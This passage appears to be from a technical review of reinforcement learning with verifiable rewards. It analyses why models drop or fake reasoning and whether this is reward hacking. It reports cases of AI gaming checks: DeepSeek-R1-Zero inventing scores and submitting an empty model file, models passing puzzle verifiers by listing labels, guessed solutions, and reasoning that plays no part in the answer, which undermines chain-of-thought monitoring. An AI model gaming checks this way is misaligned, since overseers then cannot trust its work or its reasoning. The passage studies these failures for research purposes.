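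They suspected that the model already had access to these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

The model may have memorised answers during pretraining, but Mang and colleagues say the link is only a correlation. The 63% figure is also high, so access to the answer isn't unique to Miracle Steps. Having an answer among 64 candidates is weak evidence that the model knows it.

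Stronger models made similar mistakes on a set of 32 questions chosen because the small model had never solved them with valid reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These are 2025 models and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

To reduce the problem, Mang and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. A trained model gave the score, using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and validly derived solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

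The researchers used Gemini both to shape the training and to judge which solutions were valid. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 of 0.90), and the researchers found no sign that it favoured their method. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to longer and more detailed solutions.

### Reading the reasoning to check a model

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safeguard. When a model skips its reasoning, readers can at least see that it is missing. Written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer is more misleading, because a reader may approve the answer based on steps that played no part in it. OpenAI's *What affects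 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models "will become harder to monitor" through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Part of the evidence is that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning down, although OpenAI calls this an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor them.

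## What decides which format wins

The average reward each format earns and how often the language model already uses it explain much of the difference between these experiments. A simplified model with two formats shows how these factors combine and how small a difference in layout errors could have produced the answer-only result.

### A choice between two formats

Suppose a model writes format A with probability *p* and format B otherwise. The choice depends on a logit *z*, a number that can take any value and that the network converts into a probability:

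*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of −4.6 gives 1%. If the formats earn average rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), then

expected reward = *p* × *R*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *R*(B)

Training raises or lowers *z* according to how the expected reward responds. With the two average rewards held fixed, *z* matters only through *p*. A small rise in *z* changes *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), and each unit of *p* moved from B to A changes the expected reward by *R*(A) − *R*(B). The gradient is the product:

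gradient on *z* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*R*(A) − *R*(B))

The first factor is never negative, so the reward difference alone determines the direction of the change. The first factor scales the speed of the change. It is 0.25 when the formats are equally common, 0.09 when one has a share of 10%, and 0.0099 when one has a share of 1%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the version for any number of options, in which each option's logit changes by its probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

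A rare format's probability grows even more slowly, because the same change in *z* moves *p* less when *p* is near 0 or 1. With a constant reward difference, a format takes about eight times as long to reach 50% from 1% as it does from 10%. Under natural gradient ascent, which corrects for this effect, it takes only about twice as long. The dynamics then match the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, where a type spreads if it does better than average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds this kind of selection in GRPO when the reward contains no errors. Practical optimisers rescale gradients differently, so the two-format model predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

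GRPO's division by the standard deviation also helps rare formats. If the reward is 1 for format A and 0 for format B, Mroueh's formula for the advantages implies that the speed factor changes from *p*(1 − *p*) to its square root. The share of a format at 1% then changes at a fifth of the top speed instead of a twenty-fifth. Sanyal and colleagues left this division out of their GRPO runs.

Such rescaling doesn't necessarily change where training ends up. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proves, for a simplified model and a single question, that two algorithms with different scaling follow the same average path at different speeds. With many questions, though, the scaling also determines how much weight each question gets.

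Holding the average rewards fixed is a strong assumption, because a model can get better at a format during training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives the assumption some support. It analyzes GRPO, DAPO and a related algorithm, and finds that the shares of competing strategies change faster than the outputs within each strategy. If so, a format's early reward matters more than the reward it could reach with more training. The larger models in *Echo Chamber* may be an exception, since natural language won despite starting with lower accuracy.

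### Expected reward under the composite reward

In Sanyal and colleagues' composite runs, a right answer was worth 8 points more than a wrong one, and an accepted layout was worth 7 points more than a rejected one. The difference between the two formats is therefore:

*R*(thinking) − *R*(answer-only) = 8 × (accuracy gain from thinking) − 7 × (extra layout failures from thinking)

Qwen-2.5 7B scored 6.9 points higher on GSM8K with the strict reward. If thinking caused that gain, it added 8 × 0.069, or 0.55 points of reward. Dividing by 7 gives 0.079, so thinking earns less reward than answer-only if its layout failure rate is more than about 8 percentage points higher. For example, the two formats would earn about the same reward if thinking failed 10% of the time and answer-only failed 2%. The same calculation for all six models uses their GSM8K scores.

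| Model | Accuracy gain with the strict reward (points) | Worth in reward | Extra layout failures that cancel it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.7 | −0.06 | None needed |
| Yi 6B | 1.3 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.7 | 0.38 | 5.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6.9 | 0.55 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8.2 | 0.66 | 9.4 |

Gaps of this size are plausible early in training. A think-then-answer output needs four tags in the right places, and an answer-only output needs two. If a model got each tag wrong 4.4% of the time, independently, the think-then-answer format would have a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

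Sanyal and colleagues instead attribute the result to the optimiser giving up the noisy signal from correctness for the steadier signal from format. In the two-format model, however, the signals add up, and noise doesn't change their average. Answer-only outputs can win because they earn more reward, without any separate preference for simplicity.

The gap in layout failures should shrink as the model learns the tags, and thinking would then earn more reward, but by that time it might be rare. When thinking makes up 1% of responses, the 0.55-point advantage increases its share only a twenty-fifth as fast as it would at 50%, so thinking could stay rare even after the gap has shrunk.

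The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that accuracies from separate runs can stand in for the accuracies of two formats within one run. The strict and composite runs used different prompts, and the scores come from the end of training. The calculation needs the accuracy of each format in the same composite run while both were still common, and nobody has published that. Answer-only outputs with full working may have been just as accurate as outputs with think blocks. If so, even a tiny difference in layout failures would have decided the outcome.

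The same calculation favors reasoning over bare answers. Untrained Qwen 2.5 7B gets 23.1% of GSM8K questions right when it answers directly and 91.1% when it writes out its steps. That gap amounts to 5.4 points of reward, and responses with thinking would have to fail the layout check 78 percentage points more often than bare answers to cancel it. A layout problem could easily have moved the reasoning into the answer block, but only a very severe one could have made dropping the reasoning more rewarding.

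The second assumption is that a layout error doesn't affect the points for correctness. This holds for a misplaced line break, because the program can still read the box, but an output cut off before the box loses the points for both layout and correctness. For a model that would otherwise be right 92.4% of the time, each such output loses about 14.4 points on average. Thinking would then lose its advantage if an additional 3.8% of its outputs were cut off.

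### Starting probability and group size

The formula describes an average over many samples, but GRPO learns from small groups. If 1% of outputs have a think block, a group of five contains none 95% of the time. The figure is 92% for groups of eight and 85% for groups of 16.

A group without think blocks provides no evidence about whether they help. Its advantages add up to zero, so if every output counts equally, on average it doesn't change how often think blocks appear. All the learning about thinking comes from the roughly one group in 20 that contains a think block, and usually only one output in that group has one. If that output is wrong, training makes think blocks rarer, and the next one will probably take even longer to appear.

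*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tests GRPO in a controlled setting with three equally correct answers. The more uneven the starting probabilities were, the faster and more predictably GRPO converged on one answer. Once the other two were so rare that a sampled group was unlikely to contain them, they received almost no signal and did not recover.

The prompt can lower both how often a model uses a format at the start of training and how accurate its answers are in that format. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when they gave it only the question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template, which asks for think and answer tags. A model that began training with such low accuracy would at first earn almost no correctness reward from think blocks, even if they could become useful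 later.

A format that starts out worse can catch up. The 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 7.9% with DeepSeek's template and 33.1% without one, and reinforcement learning brought both to about 40% when the training questions were varied enough. But the model wasn't choosing between layouts with separate format rewards, so it had time to learn the template. A format that competes with an established one might disappear before it improves.

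### Equal rewards and sampling noise

If both formats earn the same average reward, the gradient is zero on average. Individual groups of outputs still push the model toward one format or the other, because some outputs are right and others are wrong. Suppose a group of five has one output with a think block, and that output is the only wrong one. Under Sanyal and colleagues' correctness reward, without division by the standard deviation, its advantage is −6.4 and each of the others gets 1.6. The update makes think blocks rarer even though the think block did not cause the mistake.

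Over many groups, these pushes average to zero, but a single run can drift a long way. The drift slows as one format becomes rare, since fewer groups contain both. Noise can therefore move a model to one of two equal formats and leave it there. But if noise alone decided the format, some runs should end with think blocks and others without. Sanyal and colleagues report answer-only outputs in every composite run, which suggests either a systematic difference between the formats or a starting share of answer-only outputs already close to 100%.

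A systematic drift is possible even with equal rewards if the model also produces something worse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at this rate:

rate = *p*(A) × advantage(A) − *p*(B) × advantage(B)

Suppose 50% of outputs are answer-only, 30% have a think block and 20% fail, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both successful formats have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each format's share by its advantage gives 0.10 for answer-only and 0.06 for think-block outputs. The answer-only lead therefore grows, because that format is already more common. If no outputs failed, both advantages would be zero and this drift would stop.

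Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but it can be slow. Solving the equations for this example gives the two formats shares of 78% and 21% when failures have fallen to 1% of outputs, and 90% and 9.5% when failures have fallen to 0.1%. Fewer failures mean smaller advantages, so the shares almost stop changing long before the less common format disappears.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. They prove that, in their simplified model, this correction makes shares proportional to reward a stable equilibrium, whereas ordinary training would keep widening the leading outcome's lead. Ada-GRPO applies the same correction to formats at the start of ARM's training.

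A KL penalty also resists the drift. Adding one to the two-format model, with weight beta, gives a best achievable balance:

odds of A to B = starting odds × e^((*R*(A) − *R*(B)) ÷ beta)

If both formats earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps their starting shares. To reduce thinking from 50% to 1% of outputs, answer-only outputs would have to earn 1.38 points more at a beta of 0.3, 0.46 more at 0.1, and 0.005 more at *DeepSeek-R1*'s 0.001. Sanyal and colleagues used the two higher values, at which a tie can't easily explain complete convergence on answer-only outputs unless those outputs dominated from the start. The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and ignores other changes in the outputs, which the penalty also covers.

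In Mroueh's analysis of ordinary GRPO, the outcome also depends on the starting model. He treats training as a series of rounds and derives each round's success rate from the previous round's rate, the starting model's rate and beta. The rate settles above the starting model's rate. The argument applies only when the starting rate is above zero.

### Dividing by output length

Original GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, so the opening tag of a correct 100-token output gets four times the weight of the opening tag of a correct 400-token output. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the same division gives long wrong outputs a smaller penalty per token.

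The division doesn't always favour the shorter format, because it also increases the penalty for wrong short outputs. Suppose both formats are right 80% of the time, so GRPO gives right outputs an advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones −2. The table shows the average push on the tag that opens each format.

| Format | Tokens if right | Tokens if wrong | Average push on the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
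| Thinking | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Answer-only | 100 | 200 | 0.0020 |
| Thinking | 400 | 800 | 0.0005 |

When length doesn't depend on correctness, rewards and penalties cancel, and dividing by length favours neither format. When wrong outputs are twice as long as right ones, both formats' tags are reinforced, but the shorter format's tag is reinforced four times as strongly. Dividing by length can then favour the shorter of two formats with equal rewards. It can also strengthen a format that every output in a group already uses, because the right outputs raise the tag's probability more than the longer wrong ones lower it.

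Training with this bias doesn't necessarily produce short outputs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that the bias favours shorter outputs when a model trains only on correct samples and longer ones when it trains only on incorrect samples. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that adding incorrect samples made outputs longer. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH with GRPO, the model's outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising.

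To remove the bias, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") drops both the division by output length and the division by the standard deviation. Its code replaces the output length with a constant, such as the maximum output length, so tokens in short and long outputs get the same weight. In the paper's comparison, this stopped the runaway growth in length and made wrong outputs much shorter.

Sanyal and colleagues say they used Dr. GRPO so that length bias couldn't explain their results. However, the formula they print under that name still divides by each output's length and leaves out only the division by the standard deviation. Their table of settings lists the Dr. GRPO loss for both the GRPO and DAPO runs, so the formula may be a misprint, but confirming that would require the code.

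Software doesn't always match the printed formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by output length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Whether Sanyal and colleagues' software followed the original method or the printed formula affects how far their result applies to reinforcement learning in general. If it followed the original method, length bias is unlikely to explain the result. If it followed the printed formula, the loss itself may have favoured answer-only outputs, at least where wrong outputs were longer. Agreement between the GRPO and DAPO runs wouldn't rule this out, because both used the same loss setting.

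### Learning the layout and the reasoning together

The two-format model assumes that training follows the reward. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) shows that a run can fail for a different reason. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems without a supervised stage, so the model had to learn the layout and improve its reasoning at the same time.

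Accuracy changed with the rank of the LoRA adapter, which controls how many independent directions the weight changes can take. It was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. A second random seed gave nearly the same results at ranks 64 and 256.

Under their reward, the model is unlikely to have stopped reasoning because doing so scored higher. A right answer earns 1 point, a closing think tag earns 0.375, and text after the tag earns another 0.375. An empty think block subtracts 0.6. With everything else equal, leaving the block empty would increase the reward only if it raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. Misplaced tags alone can't explain the drop in accuracy either, because the grader removes the tags and reads the last boxed answer wherever it appears.

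Small groups do not seem to be the cause either. Increasing the group from 4 outputs to 16 raised accuracy at rank 256 only from 2.3% to 6.6%. Kazakov and Javat attribute the failure to the shape of the weight updates, which were concentrated in a few directions in the collapsed models despite the high rank. Two other types of adapter remained stable over a wider range of settings.

Kazakov and Javat measured accuracy and did not report which layouts the models used, so their results can't show which format would win if several were available. They do show that adapter settings can determine whether training works at all. Sanyal and colleagues used rank 64 throughout, but scaled the adapter differently and used different learning rates (smaller for GRPO and DAPO, larger for REINFORCE++). Their composite models stayed accurate, so this kind of collapse did not occur, but nobody has tested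 whether a different rank would have changed the winning format.

### One choice for all questions, or several

So far, the model has had a single logit shared by all questions. If it makes one choice for all of them, the relevant reward difference is the average over the training questions. ARM's forced-format tests allow a rough estimate. Long reasoning was 69 percentage points more accurate than a direct answer on GSM8K and 54 points more accurate on MATH, while the two were equally accurate on CommonsenseQA. Weighted by the number of training questions from each source, the average advantage is 46 points. That is more than enough to make long reasoning the format for every question, including the commonsense questions, where it did not improve accuracy.

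If the model can recognise the kind of question, it can have a separate logit for each kind, and the gradients on those logits can have opposite signs. Both reasoning patterns survived this way in *Select and Improve*.

The table compares the cases. "Manipulated" means researchers changed the factor or applied the repair and compared the results. "Inferred" means the explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment isolated it.

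| Case | Permitted formats | What won | Likely deciding factor | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite reward (Sanyal and colleagues) | Think and answer blocks, or an answer block alone | Answer-only outputs, often with working inside | Fewer layout failures, the prompt or a high starting share (inferred) | Strict reward (manipulated together with the prompt) |
| Nested formats (Sanyal and colleagues) | Box, answer block or full layout | Box first, full layout later | Size of the format rewards (manipulated); larger total reward for the box and its starting share (inferred) | Separate reward for the full layout (inferred) |
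| Research forecasting (Mule and colleagues) | Any text in think tags, then a prediction | Nine-token outputs | No accuracy gain from writing, and the output limit (inferred) | Supervised examples of reasoning (manipulated) |
| ARM (Wu and colleagues) | Four, from a direct answer to long reasoning | Long reasoning | Higher average accuracy on the training questions (inferred from forced-format tests) | Temporary bonus for rare formats (manipulated) |
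| Pretrained styles (Zhao and colleagues) | Three styles of worked solution | Usually one style | Pretraining data and model size (manipulated); accuracy of each style (inferred) | Stronger KL penalty with PPO, a partial repair (manipulated) |
| No-thinking label (Gan and colleagues) | A think block, or an empty one for a higher reward | Long reasoning after an empty think block | No limit on the text after the label (manipulated) | Length limit for each question (manipulated) |
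| Unused reasoning (Yu and colleagues) | A think block, then an answer block | Think blocks with little effect on the answer, on many tasks | No reward advantage for the steps the model could write (inferred from direct-answer training) | Worked examples, or a reward for reasoning that affects the answer (manipulated) |

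## Whether skipping the reasoning is reward hacking

Whether skipping the reasoning is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. A model that gives only answers, with no loss of accuracy, has met the designer's goal if that goal was just correct answers. If the designer also wanted reasoning that people could read, the model has earned full reward without providing it. This case counts as reward hacking under some definitions from earlier work but not others.

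### Definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes reward hacks as solutions that are valid in some literal sense but don't meet the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess could close its eyes. One common cause is that designers can't observe the goal directly, so they reward an imperfect measure of it. RLVR has this problem with reasoning, because a program can find a think tag but can't easily tell whether the text after it is good reasoning.

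*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and uses "reward hacking" for cases that exploit a reward or a measurement. Krakovna and colleagues wrote about specification gaming, the wider problem, in 2020.

Shortcut learning, which Geirhos and colleagues described in the same year, doesn't require a reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as relying on unintended patterns or strategies instead of the ability a task targets. A forecasting model that always picks the newer-sounding idea would be an example, whether it learned this from labels or from rewards.

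Some recent definitions are looser. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes any behaviour that diverges from the intended objective because of training on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a more measurable sign: the average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

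That sign comes from the first formal definition, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. If J is the average reward that a policy earns, a proxy and a true reward are hackable when there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. This reversal makes the proxy hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers. A proxy can therefore leave out something the owner values, here the kitchen, without being hackable, at least when the robot has only these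 fixed choices.

Hackable rewards are much harder to avoid when every possible policy is available, including random mixtures. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, both the strict and the composite reward are hackable with respect to accuracy, since a model could gain layout points while giving more wrong answers. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. For a particular training run, it is more useful to ask whether the model moved from a policy like A to one like B.

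### Two possible true rewards

Whether skipping the reasoning is reward hacking under Sanyal and colleagues' composite reward depends on whether the true reward is accuracy alone or accuracy with readable reasoning. In the table, accuracy is the share of right answers, and readable reasoning is the share of outputs with both a right answer and working that a person can follow. The percentages are made up, but the composite reward is calculated using the experiment's point values. The last two columns compare each answer-only policy with the think-then-answer policy in the top row.

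| Policy | Accepted layout | Right | Right and readable | Composite reward | Hack if the goal is accuracy? | Hack if the goal includes readable reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think block, then answer | 90% | 92% | 92% | 4.66 | – | – |
| Answer-only, full working | 98% | 92% | 92% | 5.22 | No | No |
| Answer-only, bare answers | 98% | 92% | 0% | 5.22 | No | Yes |
| Answer-only, working with more mistakes | 98% | 86% | 86% | 4.74 | Yes | Yes |

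All three answer-only policies earn more composite reward than the think-then-answer policy because they make fewer layout errors. The policy that shows full working has only moved its reasoning into the answer, so nothing of value is lost. The policy that gives bare answers is just as accurate, but it no longer produces readable reasoning. The policy that makes more mistakes is a hack by either standard, since it gains more reward from better layout than it loses from the extra wrong answers.

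A bare-answer policy could reach 92% only on a task that doesn't need written steps. On GSM8K, where untrained Qwen 2.5 7B gets about 23% right without them, such a policy would earn a composite reward of about −0.3, so training would strongly favor keeping the reasoning.

For policies whose outputs all have an accepted layout, the composite reward is 8 times the accuracy, minus 2. It ranks these policies exactly as accuracy does, so no hack against accuracy is possible among them. If two of them are equally accurate and only one writes out its reasoning, they earn the same composite reward. Skalse and colleagues count a change as a hack only if the proxy reward strictly increases, so a drift from one to the other wouldn't qualify, however much the designer cared about the missing reasoning.

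*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates its definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the goal is accuracy, the composite reward isn't hackable, because the best policy for it always gives a right answer in an accepted layout. If the goal also includes readable reasoning, the definition gives no single answer, because a policy that always gives correct bare answers and one that always gives correct worked solutions earn the same, highest composite reward. The definition is also of little use for judging the actual training runs, which stopped well short of perfect accuracy.

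### Choosing a permitted format

A model arguably isn't reward hacking when it uses a format its designer listed as acceptable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) attributes reward gaming to a reward function that incorrectly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately accepted outputs with only an answer block and told the model in the prompt that it could choose when to think, so both the prompt and the reward allowed answer-only outputs. By contrast, the model in *Logic-RL* wrote "thinking process here" in the block meant for its reasoning, which passed the check but clearly ignored the instruction.

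One reply is that permission to skip thinking doesn't extend to every problem. The composite prompt offered thinking as an option for when the model wasn't comfortable answering, so the designers presumably expected it to think about hard problems. A model that never opens a think block seems to ignore that condition.

The accuracy results offer some support for this reply, since the composite models scored 3.6 points lower on average than the strict ones. But some answer blocks contained full working, and a model that reasons about a hard problem there has arguably done what the designers expected, only in the wrong place. Breaking accuracy down by difficulty would be a better test, because if the models skipped reasoning they needed, their losses should be largest on questions with many steps.

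Lower accuracy also doesn't prove that the models hacked the reward, because wrong answers lower the composite reward too. Losing 3.6 points of accuracy lowers the reward by 0.29 points. The composite models could have offset this only if their layout success rate was at least 4.1 percentage points higher than it would have been with think blocks. If it was, they gave up accuracy for layout points, which is a hack even if accuracy was the only goal. If it wasn't, they ended up worse on both the proxy and the true reward, which is just unsuccessful training. Skalse and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are suboptimal even for the proxy. Sanyal and colleagues didn't publish the layout success rates that would distinguish these cases, so their evidence doesn't establish reward hacking.

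The intent was clearer in the experiments with a no-thinking label, which aimed to shorten responses without much loss of accuracy. The models hacked the reward by collecting the bonus while still writing thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

Sudden changes in behaviour are a well-known feature of reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and measured the true reward separately. The true reward fell with five of the proxies, and with four of those it fell sharply once the agent's network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

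In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the car on the ramp never finished its trip.

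Another proxy left out part of the goal, as the composite reward does if the designer wants readable reasoning. The agent set the level of restrictions during an epidemic, and its reward covered harm to health and the economy but not political harm. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but was politically damaging, because the public could see few signs of an outbreak.

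The drop in output length near step 600 in Sanyal and colleagues' run resembles these transitions because it was abrupt and happened as the reward jumped. However, nobody has shown that the true reward fell at that point. Even if the designer wanted readable reasoning, the shorter outputs might still have contained enough of it.

The comparison with capability is also loose. Pan and colleagues found their transitions by comparing separately trained agents, whose networks differed in size by two to four orders of magnitude. The drop that Sanyal and colleagues reported happened within one training run, in a model of fixed size. The closest comparison is a side experiment in which Pan and colleagues varied how long they trained an agent to play an Atari game. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with more training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell.

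Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the difference in difficulty between formats may become trivial in much larger models. If so, more capable models could drift less towards the simplest format, which is the opposite of the pattern in the highway example.

### Answer checks that accept lists of labels

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a clearer case, in which the check on the answer itself was too weak. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary check applies the model's output to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given labels. A model can pass by listing the labels (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west) without finding any rule.

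Helff and colleagues catch such lists by also testing each output on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list fails because the train names in it no longer appear in the puzzle. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails on the copy. Unlike TRACE, the test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning.

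Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column gives the share of the hardest puzzles that the model solved with a rule that also worked on the copy.

| Model | RLVR training | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 32 | 23 |
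| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Eight other models | No, or presumed not | 0 | 0 to 14 |

(For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 shortcuts, but its figures for the four levels add up to 83.)

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The table is weak evidence for that. Two of the three OLMo models were trained with RLVR but took no shortcuts, GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, and the OpenAI models' training methods are only presumed. The difference between the two 32B models is more suggestive, because OLMo-3.1 was trained with RLVR for longer in the same setup.

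The paper's best evidence about cause comes from two training runs. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check that uses renamed puzzles. They scored both copies with both checks throughout. In the run rewarded with the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply, ending about 3.5 points apart out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

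### Weak answer checks and loose format checks

A weak answer check gives credit for correctness to outputs that haven't solved the task, so reward can rise while accuracy falls, even if every output has a perfect layout. A loose format check may accept layouts the designer didn't want, but the model still needs a right answer to earn the correctness reward. Reward can then rise as accuracy falls only if the model gains enough layout points to make up for its wrong answers.

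Thaman describes a tool-use task with a weak check. Models had to build and evaluate a small prediction model in five steps, but the submission checker checked only for a model file and three numerical scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, invented plausible scores and submitted an empty file. DeepSeek-AI had trained this model with a strict format reward, which does nothing to prevent this kind of exploit.

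The fixes also differ. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, a better answer check removed the incentive for shortcuts. A stricter format check can bring back think blocks, but a model may fill them with text that has no effect on its answers.

Weak answer checks are also harder to detect from training data than missing think blocks, which are easy to count. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even a complete record of training can be insufficient to determine how many accepted answers are correct. Its proposed remedy requires auditors to label some responses independently.

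### Right answers from unintended methods

An answer check can also grade an answer correctly without showing how the model found it. Ren and colleagues call a correct answer a solution hack if the model guessed, searched for or recalled something where the question required a derivation. They collected 3,528 solutions that 11 models gave to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, and used a panel of up to three AI judges to look for such shortcuts.

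The judges flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. In a separate sample of easy problems, they flagged 2.2% of solutions. Among correct answers to the difficult problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of solution hacks (44.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (8.2%).

Experts with doctorates in the three subjects labelled 300 solutions to test the panel of judges. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because missed hacks outnumbered false alarms. It is less certain that the rates are lower bounds for models that rarely hack, since false alarms could outnumber missed hacks.

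Whether a shortcut counts as reward hacking also depends on what the question was supposed to test. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size by taking the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until it finds a match. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is right. A designer who wanted only the primes would have no reason to object to the search.

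Ren and colleagues tested how much three models' accuracy depended on shortcuts by using prompts that banned shortcuts and let the models decline questions. With the strictest prompt, the share of answers flagged for shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the questions. On these problems, the models mostly had no valid derivation to use instead of the shortcut.

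Ren and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could explain the behaviour. If only the final answer earns reward, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and training reinforces a lucky guess as much as a derivation. They didn't test this conjecture. Their data doesn't fit a simple version of it in which newer training always produces more shortcuts. The flagged share fell across successive versions of GPT (from 49.5% to 37.0%) and Gemini Pro (from 20.7% to 13.4%). For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next. More capable models may need fewer guesses, which would hide any effect of the reward.

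*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider disagreement about whether RLVR amplifies hacking or models inherit it from earlier training. Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This suggests that RLVR amplifies hacking, but the models differ in everything that followed pretraining, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

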